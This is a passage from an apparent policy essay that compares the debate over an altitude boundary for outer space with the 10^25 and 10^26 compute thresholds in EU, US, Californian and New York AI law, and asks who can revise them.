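Bérend's definition was also due to go into the new Section 8, which does not seem to have appeared. An FAI framework for the section, presented at the 2024 meeting, still includes suborbital records for the greatest mass lifted to 100 km. The Sporting Code's General Section, in force since 1 January 2026 (FAI, 2026), defines a spacecraft as a vehicle capable of flight in space and leaves the details to Section 8.

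The commission has not gone dormant again. The FAI (2025) called a plenary meeting for 18 March 2025, and a later FAI notice announced another for early 2026. No minutes of either meeting seem to be public, so a later decision on the boundary is possible, but nothing the FAI has published indicates one. *The FAI Astronautic Records Commission (ICARE)* (Neumann, Åkerstedt and Bérend, 2025) presented the commission's work at that year's astronautical congress. The commission has also added five "Grand Challenges" to the Sporting Code, for firsts such as a human landing on Mars, but none of them concerns the boundary.

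### Fitting the reason to the number

The comparison with the metre is a better defence than it may sound. Since 1983 the metre has been the distance that light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body in charge of units, chose that fraction to keep the metre the same length, rather than deriving it from theory. A rounder fraction would have changed every measurement in metres for no benefit. ICARE likewise updated the definition but kept the figure of 100 km, so people who relied on it had nothing to change.

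By keeping the line at 100 km, the FAI also avoided having to follow each new calculation. For a record book, holding everyone to the same height matters more than finding the ideal one. If the FAI had moved the line to 80 km in 2019, it would have faced Bérend's argument for about 110 km three years later. Both proposals are reasonable on their own assumptions, and 100 km lies between them.

But the boundary of space affects who counts as an astronaut, and making the metre a little longer would not have changed that. The new definition of the metre also helped laboratories measure length more precisely, whereas Bérend's formula is not used to check flights. Under the Sporting Code, altitude is measured from a standard model of the Earth's shape, and an official only has to check whether it exceeds 100 km. The formula is meant to explain why the number is 100, which it doesn't do very well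 if the number came first.

The original 400 kg/m² was an estimate of what a future aircraft could do, and nobody had picked the resulting altitude in advance. The commission chose 2,000 kg/m² because of the altitude it gives. If better atmospheric data shifted the result to 98 km, ICARE could adjust the parameter again to get back to 100, so no one can now use the stated reason to test whether the line is in the wrong place.

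Bérend's formula does not support every possible line, however. The air at 80 km is about thirty times as dense as at 100 km, so the formula would give 80 km only for a lift parameter of roughly 60,000 kg/m². Each square metre of wing, adjusted for its lift coefficient, would have to carry 60 tonnes, which is not true of any sensible aircraft. Under Bérend's test, the commission could justify 100 or 110 km with a believable vehicle, but not 80 km, so adopting that test in place of McDowell's did more to exclude the lower line than the choice of parameter did.

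The FAI's line is mostly used for names and records, so this does little harm. It would matter more if the European Commission, which is under pressure to update its 10^25 threshold, kept the figure and then looked for assumptions about risk that produced it. People could still tell which models were above the threshold, but would have no independent reason to think those were the dangerous ones.

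## What legal work does the altitude line do?

No treaty defines where outer space begins, so the 100 km line has no force in international law. A few countries have written an altitude into their own laws, usually to decide which permit a launch needs. Otherwise, governments have mostly regulated spaceflight according to the type of vehicle and its intended use.

### Owned below, free above

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, every country has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so a foreign airliner needs permission to enter. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country may claim any part of space, and all are free to explore and use it, so a satellite can pass over dozens of countries in a day without their permission.

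McDowell gives physical reasons for having separate rules. An object in orbit can keep going for days or millennia without refuelling or landing. It also passes over a huge area in a short time, and a collision can do damage over an equally large area. Unlike an aircraft, a satellite can't turn back at a frontier.

Somewhere between the altitudes of airliners and satellites, the rule for airspace has to give way to the rule for outer space. A government has the right to object to a foreign craft flying over its country at 90 km if that altitude counts as airspace, but not if it counts as space. Neither treaty defines the boundary. *Where does airspace end and where does outer space begin?* (2026), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, describes both 80 km and 100 km as references based on common understanding rather than formal legal definitions.

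### Sixty years on the agenda

Lawyers gave little thought to spaceflight before the first satellite went up in 1957, according to a background paper that the United Nations (UN) secretariat prepared in 1970. The UN set up its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) in 1959, and in 1966 France proposed that its Legal Subcommittee take up the definition of space, as the secretariat recounts in its *Historical summary on the consideration of the question on the definition* (2002). At the first discussion, in 1967, some delegates wanted to find the border between two natural environments, while others wanted to define space indirectly, through the devices people send there and what they do with them. Delegates are still divided in much the same way.

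The lawyers asked the committee's scientific subcommittee for criteria that would hold for the long-term future. The scientists replied in 1968 that they could not yet identify any that would permit a "precise and lasting definition". Opponents of a boundary took this as a reason to wait. But the scientists had only ruled out deriving the altitude from physical facts. Governments could still have chosen an altitude by convention, as the FAI had done.

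Italy suggested about 90 km in 1975. The Soviet Union then became the main advocate of a line. McDowell writes that it repeatedly proposed either 100 or 110 km, and that the United States rejected any definition. In its 1983 paper, the Soviet Union proposed that countries agree by treaty on a boundary no higher than 110 km, and that every country's space objects have a right of peaceful passage below it on their way to orbit and back. The delegates could not agree to form a working group on the subject until the UN General Assembly instructed them to.

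In 1987 the Soviet delegation proposed a weaker version. Any object launched into space would count as being in space whenever it was at 110 km or higher, but no country would have to accept that national sovereignty reached that high. This would have protected satellites from the claims of countries below them and postponed the question of the disputed band. The proposal failed too, and some delegations that began asking that year to drop the subject have not succeeded either. COPUOS decides by consensus, so neither side can fix a boundary or end the discussion without the other.

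In the 1990s the subcommittee turned to craft that could fly in both air and space. It did not agree on a list of questions for governments until 1995. Among the replies was a complaint that the questionnaire reflected the contradictions of the debate and would only revive it.

In May 2025 the working group was still not ready to take new decisions, according to its chair, Ian Grosner of Brazil. It is next due to meet in 2027. The official United Nations report on the session records that some delegations wanted to remove the item from the agenda, while others replied that slow progress was not a reason to stop. Canada's delegate said the subject had been thoroughly debated over several decades and saw no more room or willingness to move, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*.

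In April 2026 the subcommittee opened and closed the item in one afternoon, after 14 statements. The UN's automatic transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, shows two firmly opposed sides. Russia repeated the proposal of 1983 and called the boundary an extension of the borders between countries. The Group of 77 and China, speaking for developing countries, wanted more work on a definition. Canada, the United States and France saw no need for one, although France had originally put the subject on the agenda. Brazil and Mexico organised a side event on the topic's sixty years as an agenda item, according to the UN space office's page for the session, UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026).

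The American delegate's main evidence was that the Federal Aviation Administration had safely licensed more than 1,000 commercial launches and re-entries without an agreed boundary. This is good evidence that a national regulator can do without one, but weaker evidence about disputes between countries, because most American rockets climb over the ocean or stay above American territory.

### By place or by purpose

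Space lawyers distinguish between spatial and functional approaches. Under the spatial approach, the law that applies to a vehicle depends on where the vehicle is, while under the functional approach it depends on what the vehicle is and what it is for.

The clear advantage of the spatial approach is that, with a boundary at 100 km, a government knows how far up it is sovereign and can refuse entry. But spacecraft have to pass through the air. A spaceplane returning from orbit can travel thousands of kilometres at altitudes below 100 km, and under a purely spatial rule its operator would need permission from every country on the way. The Soviet proposals dealt with this by giving a right of passage to "space objects" going to orbit or returning to Earth. Somebody would still have had to answer questions about function, such as what a space object was and where it was going.

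Canada's delegate argued in 2026 that satellites already fly too low for any clear boundary. Besides China's low-flying Lixing-1, the delegate cited an American Gambit satellite that spent about a month in an orbit with a lowest point of 125 to 135 km, and by some reports dipped to 112 km. Both satellites stayed above the Russian and FAI lines, so they are weaker evidence against a boundary than they seem. Only objects that briefly dip to 80 or 90 km would cross either line. Canada's better argument was that a treaty is hard to amend, and engines that collect thin air for propellant could one day keep satellites in stable orbits lower than any flown so far.

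The existing treaties fit the functional approach fairly well. As Canada pointed out, countries must register objects launched into Earth orbit or beyond, whatever the height of the orbit. The Liability Convention of 1972 covers attempted launches, so space law already applies to a rocket that explodes just above the launch pad. Air law doesn't depend on height either, because it defines an aircraft as a machine that gets support in the atmosphere from the reactions of the air, other than reactions against the Earth's surface (which excludes hovercraft).

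The functional approach also has difficulties. France defined a space activity in 2026 as one whose purpose is to place a space object into outer space, which is circular unless people already know where outer space is. This is not a problem for satellites, because anyone can recognise an orbit without agreeing on where space begins. Suborbital flights are harder to classify. A sounding rocket carries instruments up for a few minutes and falls back without going round the Earth, yet some climb higher than the International Space Station. The United Nations' *Historical summary on the consideration of the question on the definition* (2020), the secretariat's sequel to its earlier history, includes a suggestion to use altitude in such cases as an objective test of whether the flight counts as a space activity.

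Each approach therefore has to borrow from the other to address its own weak point, as several delegations have concluded. In 2026, Brazil's delegate asked for a solution that takes account of both.

McDowell also objects that sorting vehicles by purpose, as the functional approach does, may work for licensing but doesn't help when a vehicle under one set of rules collides with a vehicle under the other. The Liability Convention partly answers this by making the launching country liable for damage that its space object does to an aircraft in flight, regardless of fault and at any height. The objection is stronger for two suborbital craft that collide at 90 km, since lawyers could argue about whether either was a space object.

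### Would a line have caused trouble?

McDowell traces the case against any boundary to the American legal scholars Myres McDougal and Leon Lipson. They and later functionalists feared that a line would provoke disputes about airspace violations below it, and that a line set too high would hold back future space activity. McDowell replies that these objections seem to apply to "any law about anything".

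The reply is convincing on disputes, because people can quarrel over the lack of a border as well as over a border itself. Mexico's delegate argued in 2026 that grey areas encourage operators to interpret the rules opportunistically, for instance by choosing whichever description of a tourist flight suits them.

The worry about height is harder to dismiss, because the boundary would be difficult to lower. A line at 110 km would give every country a band of sovereign territory that it had never controlled. If engineers later found a use for that band, each country would have to agree to give some of it up, whereas most laws don't create owners who can block their revision. The Soviet text of 1987 would have avoided much of this problem, since it fixed where space had certainly begun without fixing where sovereignty ended.

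Countries also had self-interested reasons for their positions. McDowell suggests that the functional approach appealed to the US establishment partly because it kept long-range ballistic missiles, which fly through space but never enter orbit, out of agreements about space objects. Russia presents the boundary as a matter of national security.

The United States has recently added a scientific argument. *Definition and Delimitation of Outer Space USA* (2024), its paper for a regional air-navigation meeting, cites Gangale's history of the Kármán line and states that no line at 100 km or any other altitude has a basis in aerodynamics or any physical significance. This overstates the case, since physics at least narrows the choice to a band that includes 100 km.

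Some lawyers have tried to avoid the choice by adding a third zone between airspace and outer space. McDowell credits Reijnen with introducing this legal regime, called "mesospace", in 1976. Others have put the zone's limits at 88 and 160 km, or at 21 and 160 km. A middle zone needs two boundaries instead of one, and Russia opposes the idea.

### Laws with a number in them

National legislatures don't have to wait for COPUOS. Australia's *Space (Launches and Returns) Act 2018*, as compiled in October 2024, defines a space object as one that is to go beyond 100 km above mean sea level, or come back from there, in whole or in part. Its definitions section does not define outer space. Parliament adopted the 100 km figure without settling where space begins, much as Denmark did.

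The Australian definition depends on the plan for the flight as well as the height. An attempt to pass 100 km counts as a launch, so a rocket meant for 120 km needs a permit even if it fails at 5 km. A part of a space object is itself a space object, even if it is meant to go only some of the way. This clause puts a booster that drops off at 60 km under the same rules as the satellite it helped to launch.

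A second category, the "high power rocket", applies below 100 km, and the minister defines it in separate rules. Laidlaw (2018), in *Bills Digest No. 15, 2018–19*, explains that the 2018 amendments extended the licensing system to these rockets. Like space objects, they need a permit, must meet insurance requirements and can be the subject of accident investigations. For a launch from Australian soil beyond 100 km, the operator of the launch site also needs a licence, and the object may go on a public register. Designing a rocket to stop at 99 km therefore avoids only some of these duties. The Australian parliament was concerned about rockets below the line, so it added lighter duties for them and left the line where it was.

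Indonesia uses its number much more ambitiously, to define the extent of its sovereignty. *UU No 21 Tahun 2025* (Republic of Indonesia, 2025), a law on airspace management, declares full and exclusive sovereignty over the national airspace and sets the airspace's upper limit at 110 km. The law took effect on 24 December 2025, according to the regional legal database JDIH Aceh Timur. The official notes to the country's earlier space law had only placed space at around 100 to 110 km (Republic of Indonesia, 2013). While the new law was still a bill, one party's group in parliament asked for a provision letting the limit follow changes in international law, citing the lack of any global agreement (*Pandangan Mini Fraksi RUU PRU*, 2025).

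A company could comply fully with Australian law and still break Indonesian law. Suppose it launches a research rocket from northern Australia, and on its way down the rocket passes through 105 km above an Indonesian island. Under Australian law the rocket is a space object, for which the company has the right permit, but under Indonesian law it has entered sovereign airspace. The two laws don't strictly contradict each other, because the Australian one sets permit requirements and doesn't determine who owns the sky.

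American launch licensing does not depend on where space begins. Federal law defines a suborbital rocket as a rocket-propelled vehicle, intended for a suborbital trajectory, whose thrust is greater than its lift for most of the powered part of its ascent. Virgin Galactic's spaceplane has wings and glides home to a runway, but it climbs on rocket thrust, so it needs a launch licence whether it reaches 50 km or 90. A jet that climbs on lift from its wings remains an aircraft. The test is close to Kármán's original question of what holds a vehicle up, and the FAA can apply it to a design before the vehicle flies.

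Some American rules still use altitudes. An uncrewed rocket counts as amateur, and is therefore exempt from launch licensing, only if its motors are below a certain total impulse and it can't rise above 150 km. Regulators chose that height as a practical limit for hobbyists, not as the edge of space. In 2026 the American delegate told COPUOS that some US states and federal agencies also have their own definitions of space, for tax law among other things, but that none of them was evidence of a definition in international law.

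### Fifty miles and a pair of wings

The line's exact altitude has mattered most to people who wanted recognition as astronauts. Eight pilots flew the X-15 above 50 miles, on 13 flights. Only Joe Walker passed 100 km, twice, in 1963. McDowell lists those who would lose their status under a 100 km line, but he omits one of the other seven, Pete Knight, who reached about 85 km in 1967.

Even within the United States, altitude alone did not decide who received astronaut wings. The Air Force gave wings to its own pilots, but Walker, Bill Dana and Jack McKay flew the X-15 as civilians for NASA. Walker had flown higher than any of the Air Force's X-15 pilots, but NASA did not give the three men wings until 2005, when he and McKay were already dead.

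Space tourism revived the argument about where space begins. By the end of 2024, Virgin Galactic had carried people above 50 miles on 12 flights, and Blue Origin had carried people above 100 km on nine. The difference in height did not affect either company's licensing.

In 2004 the FAA introduced its own badge, the commercial astronaut wings, for crews who flew above 50 miles on licensed flights. In July 2021, as tourist flights were beginning, it started requiring recipients to have also done something during the flight that was essential to public safety or contributed to the safety of human spaceflight. Most paying passengers could not meet that condition at any altitude. In December the FAA announced that it would end the programme at the end of the year, saying the wings had achieved their purpose of drawing attention to a new industry. It now publishes the names of people who fly above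 50 miles on licensed launches.

The FAA stopped awarding the badge but still uses the 50-mile line to compile a list of people who have flown that high. The line works well enough for that, but the FAA had found that height alone was a poor way to decide who deserved an honour once anyone with enough money could buy a flight.

Rescue is the one area where a person's status could have serious legal consequences. The Outer Space Treaty obliges countries to help astronauts in distress, while the Rescue Agreement of 1968 refers to the "personnel of a spacecraft". A tourist might be neither an astronaut nor personnel. The Outer Space Institute, a research network, urged COPUOS members in 2026 to read the duty as covering everyone in distress anywhere in space. Moving the boundary from 100 km to 80 km would not help a tourist stranded in orbit, who is in space under any definition.

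### Why governments could leave it open

Governments have regulated spaceflight since the 1950s without agreeing on where space begins. The secretariat's 2020 history includes the argument that no delegation had reported a specific case in which the lack of a boundary compromised aviation safety. For most of that time, very few countries could launch anything. The leading two, the Soviet Union and the United States, both wanted to fly satellites over other countries, so neither had much reason to contest the other's right to do it.

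The treaties also make each government responsible for its own country's launches. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and under the Liability Convention, it may have to pay for damage they cause. A launch company therefore has a regulator from the moment it plans a flight, and the victim of an accident has a government to claim from. Neither depends on the height at which something goes wrong. No treaty makes governments responsible in this way for the AI models their companies train, so a legislature that relies on a compute threshold to decide who has duties has fewer other rules to rely on if the threshold is in the wrong place.

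It also helped that little happens in the disputed band, where most of the traffic is rockets and returning spacecraft that pass through in minutes. Pakistan's delegate said in 2026 that a clear boundary was essential, but added that Pakistan had not yet needed to set one because all its planned satellites would fly well above the disputed area. Compute thresholds, by contrast, fall in a range where developers are already active. Many models have been trained with around 10^25 operations, so moving the cutoff slightly can change which developers have duties.

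The lack of disputes may also be due to countries' inability to detect foreign craft overhead. In the debates around 1980, opponents of a boundary argued that most countries could neither observe nor control it. If so, a foreign craft might have crossed a country's territory at 90 km without the government knowing there was anything to complain about. The lack of disputes therefore shows that the missing boundary caused few visible problems, but not that it caused none, as the United States claimed.

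These conditions are becoming less secure. More companies are launching spacecraft, tourist flights peak inside the disputed band, and air-breathing engines may one day let satellites operate close to it. Indonesia has already claimed the airspace up to 110 km, and South Africa's delegate warned in 2026 that countries should not treat the lack of an agreed line as an invitation to settle the matter on their own.

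## How did 10^25 and 10^26 enter AI law, and who can change them?

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26 in October 2023, and the European Union's negotiators agreed on 10^25 that December. California, New York and South Korea later adopted 10^26. No government seems to have revised either number since, although several of the laws include a procedure for doing so. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state department can only recommend a change, and the legislature decides.

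### Numbers chosen around GPT-4

The leading model in late 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI never published its training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold of 10^25 is half of that, so the AI Act would cover GPT-4 from the start. The Commission said in December 2023 that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The American threshold of 10^26 is about five times the estimate for GPT-4. No known model had reached it when Biden signed the order, so it would apply to later models.

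Neither government seems to have published a calculation linking its number to a level of danger. Officials in 2023 picked powers of ten on either side of the compute used to train the best model on the market, which its makers were already trying to surpass. The FAI also rounded its number, but it started from a stable property of the atmosphere.

The executive order did have one provision that looks like a judgement about danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the order's definitions, which set a threshold of only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. That is a thousandth of the general figure, presumably because a specialised model could help somebody design a pathogen long before it was large by ordinary standards.

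### What crossing 10^25 sets off

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. Article 51 puts a model in the "systemic risk" class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

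The presumption ties a definition based on the most advanced models, which change every few months, to a threshold that stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it. A model just above the threshold was close to the leaders in 2023. A new model of that size may be well behind them today, but the presumption still applies to it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the burden of proof is on the developer. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to meet the extra duties in Article 55. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and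 tampering.

The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the results of capability tests and the number of users. The Commission says that for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the degree of autonomy or the use of tools "can be decisive".

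Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

*Legal Considerations* describes the EU's threshold as sufficient but not necessary to put a model in the class. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong, because a developer can rebut the presumption. But the description identifies the main difference from Biden's order, under which a general-purpose model's coverage depended only on the compute figure.

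A company that ignores these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company merely for refusing to supply information, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

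### Who may move the European figure

The Commission can change 10^25 by a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of an EU law without the full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make a change necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art".

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. As hardware improves, large training runs get cheaper, and more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. The Act doesn't specify which consideration should prevail.

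The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, restates the conditions on the Commission's power:

- The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews itself for another five years, unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes this.
- Either institution can revoke the power at any time.
- Either can block an individual delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

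This is quick by the standards of legislation. If the Commission adopted a new figure on 1 January, it could normally take effect by early April, or by early July if the Parliament or the Council wanted more time. Heim and Koessler's estimate of fourfold annual growth implies that frontier training compute rises by about 40 percent in three months and doubles in six, so a new threshold would be only a little out of date when it took effect. The time the Commission takes to decide matters much more than the time allowed for objections. Three years have passed since the negotiators chose 10^25, and at the estimated rate compute would have grown 64-fold.

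The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, and the phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission. If the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays the same. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on the overlap between the AI Act and product-safety laws by 2 August 2027, but it sets no deadline for the compute threshold.

### The review of 10^25

The Commission was considering a change before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission intended to brief member states on its plan to update the figure. The briefing was planned for the 18 September meeting of the European AI Board, on which the governments sit.

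France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported revising the threshold and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already allows rebuttal, so they presumably wanted a clearer or more practical procedure. Bengio's support matters because he has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI and has no obvious interest in sparing French and German companies.

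In early February 2026 the review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Procedural rules for enforcement came first on the list. The Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether this meant postponing it beyond 2026.

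The Commission was planning to review the threshold while putting off work on the criteria for designating individual models. This is awkward because raising the threshold would leave more models below it, and those criteria would have to catch any dangerous ones among them.

In April, when no change had yet been promised, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The article presents the issue as an early test of whether the AI Act can adapt to the market while staying predictable for companies. These aims conflict because a company deciding on the size of its next model would like to know the threshold a year ahead, but a threshold set that early may not suit the models developers are training by then.

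The Omnibus gave the Parliament and the Council a chance to change the number themselves. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the European Union's official text. The law came into force on 27 July. Its 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act include a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems and a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. None of them changes Article 51. According to Bertuzzi's report of July 2025, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification of EU digital law, since it could act alone.

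A week later, on 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The rules had applied to developers for a year, but the Commission had not been able to fine them. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies with models in the systemic-risk class received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, so the 10^25 threshold was already affecting how much they had to tell the regulator.

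In November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That month the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work and presented a survey of recent technical developments, including AI's growing role in AI research. Such a survey could support a decision on the threshold, but no decision seems to have followed.

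In early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing it, announced that any model below it belongs in the systemic-risk class, or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The AI Office evidently knows of some systemic-risk models, since it sent their developers extra questions. Without the list, outsiders can't easily tell which models the Commission is treating as systemic risks, or whether any developer has successfully rebutted the presumption. They therefore have little evidence on whether the rebuttal and designation procedures are making up for an old threshold.

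Since August 2026, the delay has also put developers just above an outdated threshold at risk of a fine of 3 percent of their turnover. Before then, they had duties but could not be fined. Raising the threshold would remove that risk for some companies, but it would also release them from duties that the AI Office has just started to check. The Commission has not said publicly how it weighs these considerations, so any explanation for the delay is a guess.

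### The American figure outlives its order

Biden's executive order 14110 required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. The order also set a reporting threshold for large computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second, which may be why ABC News mistook the 10^26 total for a speed.

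The order also contained a broader definition based on what a model could do, covering models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Companies would have found this hard to apply because they would have had to judge their own models' performance at such tasks. The compute figure was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce produced a more detailed definition. The order required the department to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis".

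This gave the department more freedom than the European Commission has. It could have replaced compute with another measure, and no one, including Congress, had a formal veto. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have kept 10^26. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The most flexible of the procedures therefore lasted less than fifteen months, and the department never used it to change the number.

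*Legal Considerations* describes the trade-off between letting an agency write a definition and putting it in a statute. An agency can usually update a definition faster than a legislature can and often has more technical expertise. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and gives opponents fewer grounds for challenging it in court. The paper suggests that a legislature can combine the two approaches by writing a basic definition into the statute and letting an agency fill in and update the details.

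Recent court decisions have made it harder for US federal agencies to change a compute threshold. Federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. A change to a threshold would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if the statute explicitly allowed the agency to make it.

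### Two versions of a Californian bill

California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener sponsored in 2024, adopted the 10^26 figure and went through two quite different versions. *Legal Considerations* compares them.

The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The second test was meant to keep the bill from becoming obsolete as training methods improved. A developer who matched that performance with a tenth of the compute would still have been subject to the law.

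Some stakeholders objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum cost. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. It covered a model made by further training a covered model only if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

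The cost test made no immediate difference, because in 2024 it already cost more than $100 million to perform 10^26 operations. Its effect would have grown as computing became cheaper. Under the final version, the compute needed for a model to be covered was

the greater of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

If the price had fallen until 10^26 operations cost $50 million, a developer could have performed up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. At $12.5 million, the limit would have been 8 × 10^26. The threshold would have risen automatically as hardware became more efficient, whereas the EU's Article 51 leaves adjustments for hardware efficiency, among other developments, to the Commission's judgement.

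The May version would have covered more models as algorithms improved, to avoid missing dangerous ones, while the final version would have covered fewer as prices fell, to avoid burdening developers of ordinary ones. A legislature could include both tests, but it would have to decide how to treat a model that costs little to train and performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

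The final version of California's *SB 1047* would also have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have included a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had missed the first deadline, 10^26 would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency could have changed the number of operations but not the $100 million figure, which only the legislature could have changed.

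Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly quotes in its analysis of a later bill, he asked for rules based on empirical study of how AI systems are developing. He added that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

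### California's yearly recommendation

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report shaped a narrower bill, SB 53. He signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law is mainly about transparency, and it kept the 10^26 figure even though Newsom had objected to singling out the largest models.

The law has two levels of duty. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. The most demanding duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million, including those of affiliated companies. These larger developers must also publish a framework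 describing how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe.

A start-up with $50 million in revenue could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish such a framework. The California Legislature was evidently aware of this gap. It wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

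An earlier draft would have made the law easier to adjust by letting the state's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists the removal of the power among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Another of these changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

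The department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and once a year after that. The California Department of Technology sets out what the law requires it to consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply to them
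- how simple it is to work out whether a model or developer is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

Most of the items on this list favour a quantity like training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. The list doesn't separately include how well a definition tracks danger, although the department must consider developments relevant to the law's purposes, which include dealing with catastrophic risk. The department's main instruction is to keep the term "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Taken literally, this makes the Californian threshold closer to a cutoff for naming things, like the FAI's line, than to a cutoff for danger. The department could therefore have reason to recommend a higher number even if models at 10^26 were becoming more dangerous.

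The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of reports due to the legislature, listed no completed report in August. None seems to have appeared by early December, but the deadline is some weeks away.

If the department recommends a new figure on 1 January 2027, the legislature can pass a bill during that year's session, and an ordinary bill would then take effect on 1 January 2028. That would take a year, while the European procedure allows three to six months for objections. Legislators could also ignore the recommendation. California's timetable is stricter because it requires a review every year, but the EU can change its figure faster.

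With the attorney general's power gone, only the legislature can extend the law to smaller developers, or relieve them of their reporting duties if 10^26 becomes an ordinary amount of compute. The revenue test will exempt some of them from the heavier duties, at least until their revenues grow.

### New York, South Korea and Washington

New York's legislature passed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, as noted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). That version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, much like the final SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but identifies large developers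 by annual revenue of $500 million instead of spending on compute. It requires these developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Before its law took effect, New York changed the test that accompanies the compute threshold but left the threshold alone. Copying California lets companies use one calculation for both states. It also makes a later change more awkward, because once one state makes a change, the two laws will no longer match.

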